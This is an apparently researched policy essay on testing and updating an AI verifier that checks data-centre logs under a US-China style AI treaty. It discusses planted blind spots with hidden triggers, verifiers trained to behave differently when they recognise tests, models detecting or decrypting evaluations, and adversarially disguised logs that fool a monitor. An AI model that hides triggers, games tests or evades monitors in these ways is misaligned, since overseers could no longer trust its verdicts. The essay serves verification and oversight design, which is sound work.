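(16 − 5) − (3 − 5) = 13 percentage points.

Subtracting the old rates matters because A's data centres may simply be harder to judge than B's, which would affect both versions.

### Why retraining breaks correct verdicts

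Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 2% in the example. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one model with the other turns 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

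A and B should expect many negative flips from U3 even if everyone is honest, so the total is poor evidence of sabotage. However, a cluster of 120 flips among one party's violations needs an explanation.

Updated language models can also fail at tasks their old versions handled correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, about the verifier's size. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

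Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35% this way, with almost no loss of accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to adapters that developers retrain after replacing the base model. A and B would have to retrain U2 in this way after installing U3. The *MUSCLE* method removed up to 40% of negative flips, but only 1% to 5% where the two versions differed greatly in performance.

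Adding a new category also causes negative flips, because it narrows the margins around the old categories. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, reduced these flips on a large image test from 9.15% to about 6%. U2 adds a new type of training run, so it may have the same effect on the old types.

None of these methods eliminates flips entirely, and training the new version to imitate the old one could also copy a blind spot if wrong labels make the old version's mistakes look correct. People should review the remaining flips, at least those on violations. The tests should also include logs that somebody has tried to disguise. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated model can be fooled by manipulated inputs that the old one withstood.

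### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If a verifier fails on a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Under this rule, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the verifier, 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.1%. If those tests cover 30 kinds of violation equally, there are only 100 of each, and the bound for any one kind is 3%.

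The rule assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but a cheating party chooses its own cases. Suppose U3 has a blind spot with a trigger that appears by chance in one log per million. The probability that 3,000 random tests include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

U3 would almost certainly pass, and the 0.1% bound would be correct for random logs. But A could still put the trigger in every log it wanted to hide. A and B would need about three million random logs for a 95% chance that at least one contained the trigger, and producing that many would take 150 years if each party produces 10,000 a year. A longer trigger might never occur by chance.

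Random tests are therefore good for finding accidental flaws, but A and B have to rely more on controlling the training and searching the finished model to guard against a planted blind spot.

### A procedure for U2

A and B could test the adapter in this order:

1. **Agree on public tests.** These include the worked examples in the specification, such as the log with a repeated hour. Engineers can use them while building U2, so passing them is a minimum.
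2. **Sign a decision rule before seeing any results.** The rule could combine the pass marks for planned adapters, including the one-point limit on losses for any old type of violation, with a limit of two points on any shift in missed violations or false alarms between the parties.
3. **Run secret tests.** Each party writes its own, aimed at the kinds of cheating it suspects.
4. **Stage violations.** Each party deliberately breaks a rule on a small scale in its own data centre, and the logs go through the ordinary queue.
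5. **Run both versions in parallel.** For three months, the old version's verdicts count and people read every log on which the two disagree.
6. **Switch, but keep the old version ready.** If U2 misses a staged violation that the old version catches, the old version takes over again while the engineers investigate.

Before staging a violation, a party should lodge a hash of a description of the violation with the secretariat. Otherwise a party caught cheating could claim it was running an exercise. There should also be a cap on the size and number of exercises, so that nobody can complete a forbidden model over several of them. B can't stage anything in A's data centres without A's help, but in its own data centres it can test the methods it suspects A of using.

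The one-point limit in step 2 demands a lot of tests. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built software that accepts or rejects new models by rules of this kind. Their most general formula for the number of tests is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in the measurement and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, A and B would need about 15,000 examples of each type of violation, far more than they could stage. But they are comparing two versions on the same logs, and only the logs on which the versions disagree affect the difference. If that is 2% of them, about 540 examples are enough. Renggli and colleagues found shortcuts that reduce the number up to a hundredfold for some common rules.

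CTBTO's long trial of NET-VISA beside its older program is a precedent for parallel running. Three months of parallel running would give the verifier about 5,000 logs, nearly all of them honest. These would provide useful evidence about false alarms but very little about missed violations, so staged violations have to continue throughout.

A and B can get more evidence quickly by replaying stored logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe doing this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave new models the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and measured how often the replies broke the rules. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, apparently because the test software differed from the live system. A and B should therefore replay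 logs on the verifier's actual hardware and software.

In the U3 example, A and B would catch more violations if they kept the old version running after the switch and had people review every log that either version flags. The two versions together would miss 60 of the 2,000 violations, compared with 190 for U3 alone, but false alarms would rise from 210 to 470. Sheng and Lu tried to reduce this effort by predicting which cases to send back to the old model. No single signal worked best for every task and update, so A and B would do better to run both versions on everything.

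The conditions for returning to the old version need to be as specific as the conditions for replacing it. If either party could demand a return at will, A could reverse any update that worked better than A wanted.

### Scoring secret tests

Both parties have the verifier's weights, so B can run its secret tests on its own computers without showing them to anyone. But if B announces that U2 has failed, A will suspect that B invented the failure. B can publish the failed logs so that A can check them against the hash B lodged earlier, but doing so reveals those tests and may expose details of B's data centres.

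*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove only the score. One side loads its model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed computer, and the other loads its encrypted tests. The computer runs the tests, releases a single result, and signs it together with hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.

Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-weight model on ordinary processors and was about 100 times slower than a GPU. At the price measured for the prototype, a test with 10,000 logs of 4,000 tokens would cost about $2,300. The test would take roughly eight months on one machine, but could take under three days on 100. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a GPU, so A and B would have to test the exact version they plan to install, probably on GPUs with secure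 modes.

They would also have to trust the maker of the sealed computer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on a result from hardware it trusts. But the tests would then leak if any one of those machines were compromised. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this, but they require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

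A signed score doesn't establish that the tests were fair. B could label honest logs as violations so that A's adapter would fail. The parties could open a random tenth of each secret test set after the vote and check the labels together. If 50 of B's 1,000 labels were false, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them.

The verifier should also have no access to the test answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. That model had access to the open internet, but a verifier can be tested without a network connection.

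### How secret tests wear out

Every result reveals something about the tests. If A submits an adapter, learns that it failed, changes it and tries again, A may eventually have an adapter that does better on those tests but not on other logs. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can happen easily and gives a safer method for checking many versions on the same data.

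Renggli and colleagues calculated how much larger a test set must be if developers reuse it. To measure accuracy within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, their general method needs about 46,000 examples for one model. For 32 successive models, it needs 63,000 if the developers never learn the results, and 157,000 if they learn after each attempt whether the model passed. The last figure is largest because 32 pass-or-fail answers can occur in 2³² different sequences, and each new model may depend on all the earlier answers.

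In practice, reusing a test set has caused less overfitting than this theory suggests. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers had probably tested models on the same 50,000 images thousands of times, and the best models still did well on new images. The paper suggests that part of the reason is the number of possible answers, since tests with more of them are harder to overfit. This is less reassuring for the verifier, because it gives only two answers and a saboteur would be trying to exploit the tests.

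A and B should therefore count submissions and retire a secret set after an agreed number, perhaps ten. Renggli and colleagues' software raises an alarm when a test set reaches its limit, then releases the old tests to developers for practice. A and B could similarly add retired tests to the public set.

### When the verifier recognises a test

A passing result is useful only if the verifier behaves the same way in ordinary use. Current models can often tell tests from real use, so a verifier could behave differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies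 did better than its predecessors.

Williams and colleagues found an even wider gap. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam.

The problem would arise whichever country supplied the verifier's base model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. Test recognition can also develop without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a part of its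 training that included no such tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative, and they come from a few days' work on one task.

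Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models acted less safely in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A model that recognizes a test can therefore seem either less safe or safer than it would be in real work.

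Studies of models' internal activity give some reason for concern that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one internal sign of test recognition moderately increased misbehaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

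These were chatbots and agents with long, varied tasks. A verifier that reads a log and answers REPORT or CLEAR has fewer signs of a test to detect and less incentive to act on them, so accidental test recognition is probably a smaller danger for U2. Recognition that someone deliberately trains into the verifier is more worrying. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. If A did this to the verifier, the blind spot would be active in ordinary use and disappear during tests. Even three million test logs would not reveal it, because the 3/n bound would apply only to logs that looked like tests.

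Staged violations in the ordinary queue are the best defence, provided they look like the other logs. A and B could check this by asking the verifier's base model to pick out the staged logs, as Li and colleagues did with transcripts, and by training a separate program to do the same. If either does much better than chance, the staged logs need more work. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model might conceal what it recognises. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A and B have the weights needed to do this.

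If the tests are still easy for the verifier to recognise, the approval board should treat a pass as inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Reopening old verdicts

Running an approved update on the sealed logs will produce some verdicts that differ from those already given. Most of these differences may be new mistakes. In the example with U3, 70 of the 8,000 honest logs changed from a correct CLEAR to a false REPORT. At that rate, an archive of 100,000 honest logs would produce about 875 new false alarms. If the archive also held ten violations that the old version had missed, and U3 caught six of them, fewer than one in 100 of the new alarms would be real.

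A new REPORT should therefore send an old log to human reviewers without cancelling the earlier verdict. The reviewers could start with the logs where U3's confidence is highest and with the type of violation the update was meant to catch. If U3 instead clears a log that led to a finding against B, B should be able to have the finding reviewed. B can't take back any secrets it showed the inspectors, but the parties can correct the record and lift a penalty.

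If the parties have lowered the alarm threshold since the original verdict, U3 may flag an old log only because the standard has changed. Such a disagreement should not reopen that verdict. The reviewers should judge the log by the rules in force when it was made, so the parties need to keep the old baseline along with the logs.

Rereading the archive also gives a party that has hidden violations a reason to vote against every better verifier. A time limit of, say, two years would weaken this motive, but a party could then escape by delaying the update for two years. A and B could instead allow 60 days between approving an update and rereading the archive, during which either could declare past violations without a penalty. The previously undeclared training would still count against that party's limit, so declaring it would have a consequence, though a smaller one than being caught.

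## The cost of a verifier that falls behind the systems it monitors

While A and B test an update and vote on it, the old version keeps judging logs. It becomes less reliable for three reasons. It meets inputs unlike those it learned from, such as the new type of training run that U2 covers. People discover unpatched flaws in its software. And the AI that a cheating party could use to disguise a violation becomes more capable, while the verifier's abilities stay the same.

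A and B should track the three separately because the remedies differ. An adapter can enable the verifier to handle a new type of log and a patch can fix a security flaw, but a capability gap may require a new base model.

### Detectors tested on newer material

Nobody appears to have measured how fast a frozen model gets worse at reading data-centre logs, but researchers have measured large declines in other detectors.

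*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had come across online in 2024. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Detectors retrained on the new material did better. The material also covered 52 languages and came from real websites, so how new the fakes were probably explains only part of the drop.

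Programs that detect AI-written text have a similar weakness. Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested 12 of them in *RAID* on text from 11 language models and found that models a detector had not seen before could easily fool it.

Malware is a closer parallel because malware writers change their programs partly to escape detection. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on a year of Android apps. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. When they kept retraining it on a small number of newly labelled apps, it missed about 9% of malware and raised false alarms on about 0.5% of harmless apps. In *LAMDA* (2025), Haque and colleagues confirmed that standard classifiers perform worse over time, using more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025.

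The verifier may decline less gradually than a malware detector, because only a few organisations run very large data centres, whereas thousands of people write malware and change it at different times. When A's engineers adopt new training software, all of A's logs may change in the same week. A and B therefore need to watch for unfamiliar logs between scheduled tests. A simple program could count the logs that have no close match among the verifier's training examples. A sudden rise would be a reason to begin work on an adapter, even if the verifier's confidence scores were still high.

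### Known flaws that wait for a certificate

US government agencies have to protect sensitive data with cryptographic software certified under a standard called FIPS 140. Each certificate covers one exact version, so software with a new security patch is uncertified until it passes a review, which has often taken more than a year.

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, therefore offers its customers two streams of this software. One contains certified versions whose known flaws remain unfixed, and the other contains fixes that may not be certified yet. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for American agencies, leaned towards using the fixes before they are certified in a 2025 policy. That advice is harder for A and B to follow, because the fix might come from a rival.

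Unlike an aging detector, a security flaw may do no harm for years and then make the verifier useless on the day someone finds it. Cutting the verifier off from the internet does not solve the problem, because the logs come from A, the party under inspection. If a flaw in the parser lets a specially written log take control of the computer, A can submit one through the ordinary queue. Once such a flaw is known, both sides should stop relying on CLEAR verdicts until they have patched it and reread the affected logs.

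### How fast the capability gap grows

The most widely used measure of AI's growing abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then checks which ones a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. Task length therefore measures difficulty, not how long the model runs.

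The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Then growth became faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart had horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. METR's latest results, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a verifier frozen for a year would face AI with a horizon

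2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

times as long as when the parties approved it.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely, shows a similar pace. The best models scored under 1% when it appeared in March 2026, according to "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). A verifier update that started in March and took the full 360 days of the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure would still have been pending in November.

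The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with a 12-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes. A tenfold increase in horizon also does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

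The results may also overstate what AI does in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own data on their employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts. A and B therefore shouldn't base their update schedule on METR's chart, although all these sources indicate that AI is improving.

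### When a weaker model judges a stronger one

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight depends on the gap in ability between a monitor and the system it monitors. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another, for example by hiding a backdoor in a program. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

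The researchers used the results to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. They assumed the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code is the game closest to the verifier's work, and oversight would fail in it nine times out of ten. These figures are projections from curves fitted to games, and the verifier would have help that the players lacked, such as signed records. But the differences between games suggest that the damage from a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so A and B have to measure it on their own logs.

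Stronger AI also makes it easier to use the shared weights to find inputs that fool the verifier. A's AI can write a disguised log, run the verifier on it, and try again until the answer is CLEAR. A computer can score each attempt automatically, and current models are strongest at tasks like this. Deciding whether odd code is innocent takes judgement, which is improving more slowly. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

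A and B could measure the gap by imitating this attack. Every three months, a joint team could have the best available model disguise 200 staged violations, then record how many the verifier clears. If that number rose from 10 to 30 in six months, it would be better evidence that the verifier needs a new base model than any general benchmark.

Even a new verifier would start somewhat behind. If the parties built it on a model with published weights, that model would probably be weaker than the best private ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute also reported in December that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

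A limit on AI development would slow the growth of the gap but would also restrict the verifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Training U3's base model from scratch would therefore need

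6 × 8 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations,

which is allowed but subject to approval. On the same amount of text, the limit would stop the parties at about 40 billion weights, and larger models that already existed could stay in use.

### How often to update

Suppose each update costs C, including the work of testing it and the risk that it is a bad one. Just after an update, the verifier misses nothing because of its age. The harm per month then grows at a steady rate g, so it averages gT/2 if the parties update every T months. Together, the two costs come to

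average cost per month = C/T + gT/2.

Updating more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to T is −C/T² + g/2, and setting this to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2C/g).

For example, suppose that testing an update is as bad as missing 8 violations, and that there is a 5% chance of a bad update, which would be as bad as missing 200. Measured in missed violations, C = 8 + 0.05 × 200 = 18. If the verifier misses one more violation per month for every month since its last update, g is 1 and the best interval is √36 = 6 months. If g quadruples, the best interval halves to √9 = 3 months.

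| Interval | Average cost when g = 1 | Average cost when g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 15 |
| 12 months | 7.5 | 25.5 |

The table shows that A and B don't need to find the exact interval. Waiting twice as long as they should raises the cost by only 25%, but waiting four times as long more than doubles it.

Slow approval does more damage than a slightly wrong interval. The formula assumes that an update is fresh when the parties install it. If approval takes L months, the update is L months old on its first day, which adds gL to the average cost. When g is 1, a treaty procedure of about 12 months would add 12, twice the entire cost of updating every six months. When g is 4, it would add 48. The approval board's timetable for U2, from 1 March to 15 May, would add 2.5 when g is 1 and 10 when g is 4. Updating more often cannot remove this cost, even if the parties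 review several updates at once.

Nobody has measured g for a verifier, but there is some evidence of how fast AI progress is accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. If g grew by the same factor, a best interval of 6 months would shrink to about 4.2 months (5.3 to 3.5 across the range). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

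The model leaves out several things that matter. Harm probably grows in jumps, when engineers change their methods or somebody finds a flaw, so A and B need to be able to update the verifier between scheduled dates. The cost of an update also depends on the interval between updates, since a change that covers two years of new methods is harder to test than one that covers three months.

More seriously, there may be no single g. If B's cheating would hurt A at a rate of 1 and A's would hurt B at a rate of 4, A would want an update every 6 months and B every 3, even if both were honest. If A is cheating, it gains from the delay and wants no updates. The average is also the wrong measure if one missed run could produce a forbidden model. The parties should then agree on the maximum verifier age they can tolerate and set the schedule to stay within it.

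### Advance notice of new methods

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. A and B could also require notice of new training methods. Suppose A has to give 90 days' notice before using a new type of training run and supply sample logs from a small trial. If examining an adapter takes 75 days, the verifier can be ready when the first large run begins. The superintelligence agreement would go further by limiting medium-sized runs to methods on an approved list.

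Requiring parties to give notice of new methods helps only with unfamiliar inputs, not security flaws, and a party planning to cheat will not announce how. The requirement still helps because a run that uses an undeclared method breaks the rules even if its size is legal, so inspectors need to prove only that the method was undeclared.

Requiring A to give notice of new methods and wait up to 90 days would reveal some of its research and slow it down. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a notice of new methods would reveal more. A 90-day wait would also take up most of the 3.6 months in which the time horizon doubles. B should not be able to extend the wait by voting against the adapter, since it could then block any method that gave A an advantage. If the adapter isn't ready after 90 days, A should be free to start using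 the method, with inspectors checking those runs by hand.

### Measuring power instead of reading logs

Some checks depend much less on a model's ability. Baker and colleagues describe sensors outside the chips that record measurements such as power use. Inspectors could then compare the energy the data centre used with the energy its declared work would need. At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 GPU-hours. At 700 watts per chip, this uses about 490 megawatt-hours. If A's declared work accounts for 300 megawatt-hours but the meter shows 800, A would have to explain the other 500, even if its logs were written well enough to fool the verifier.

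A power meter shows how much computing took place but little about its purpose, since answering millions of users' questions can use as much electricity as training. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved problems, such as estimating how much power a declared job should use, and expect that states could probably evade these sensors until research progresses.

The meter will still be accurate in ten years, but the limit it enforces may be outdated. If better algorithms let A train the same model with a tenth of the operations, a training run within the limit can produce a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley therefore calls training compute a "feasible warning indicator" and expects that states will have to change what they monitor. With physical checks, the verifier would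 need fewer updates, but the governments would have to revise the agreement itself, which is slower.

### A frozen core with a newer adviser

A and B could also run two models side by side permanently, as they would with a disputed U2 and the old version. A small frozen core would give the official verdicts, and a newer model could only add logs to the list that people review. The parties could replace the newer model every month after a fairly quick check, because it could not clear a log that the core had reported.

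Each side could supply an adviser model to review the other side's logs and flag at most 25 of them a month, which would limit how much of the inspectors' time a sabotaged adviser could waste. This also suits rivals because each side can choose a model it trusts without the other's permission.

B's adviser could leak secrets through its choice of which logs to flag. If A supplies 10,000 logs a year, or about 833 a month, there are about 2¹⁵⁸ ways to flag 25 of a month's logs, so the adviser could pass on at most 158 bits a month this way, or about 20 bytes. That is too little for a model's weights but enough for a short encryption key. A could reduce the leak by mixing in some randomly chosen logs before B's inspectors saw the list.

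B might also hesitate to put its best model in a sealed room inside A's data centre, where A could try to steal the weights. B would probably send a published model instead, which might be several months behind A's own, so the adviser would narrow the capability gap but not close it.

### Expiry dates that do not switch the verifier off

An expiry date should not switch the verifier off, because that would reward stalling. FIPS 140 certificates expire less abruptly. NIST, the American standards agency, set 21 September 2026 as the date when certificates under the older version of the standard would move to a historical list. Agencies can keep using software on that list in existing systems but should not buy it for new ones.

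A CLEAR verdict could carry less weight as the verifier ages, while a REPORT verdict keeps its full effect. Suppose inspectors check 2% of cleared logs by hand once a version is a year old, 4% after 15 months and 8% after 18. If party A has hidden violations in 12 cleared logs, the chance that inspectors pick at least one rises from 22% at one year to 63% at 18 months. Hand checks expose secrets, so both parties would have a growing reason to approve a successor, though a party with few secrets could wait longer.

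Fixed dates also fit badly with the evidence from malware detection, where a classifier lost much of its accuracy in six months. A and B should let the extra checks begin earlier if the verifier misses more staged violations or clears more disguised ones. The date would then matter only if they couldn't agree on the test results.

### Whether a weak but trusted verifier is enough

A serious argument for accepting an old verifier is that checking is often easier than doing. Finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given number might take months, but anyone with a simple program can multiply them to check the answer. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to AI, using GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, to check code from GPT-4. By sending the most suspicious code to a few trusted people, they caught many more planted backdoors than with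 simpler methods. A verifier that only had to add up computing time and pick out the strangest logs would not have to match the systems it monitors.

An old verifier's weaknesses are also better known. Suppose it catches 70% of violations, while an update would catch 90% but might contain a blind spot that hides everything A wants to hide. If q is the probability of the blind spot, the update catches 0.9 × (1 − q) of A's violations on average, so the old version is better when

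q > 1 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 22%.

But the old version will not keep catching 70%. If new methods and better disguises reduce its share to 45% over the next year, the parties should prefer the update unless they think a blind spot is more likely than not. Prime numbers are also a misleading comparison, because nobody can make a wrong product look right, whereas A can use its best AI to write a false log that does.

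The argument is strongest for tasks with exact answers, such as checking signatures, comparing hashes and totalling GPU-hours. A and B could freeze the code for these tasks for years, apart from security patches. The argument is weakest for reading code and explanations, where stronger AI helps the cheating side most. Daley writes that experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for the nuclear test ban, and argues that AI verification needs "short, revisable cycles" instead. The model that reads A's and B's code would probably need an update every few months.
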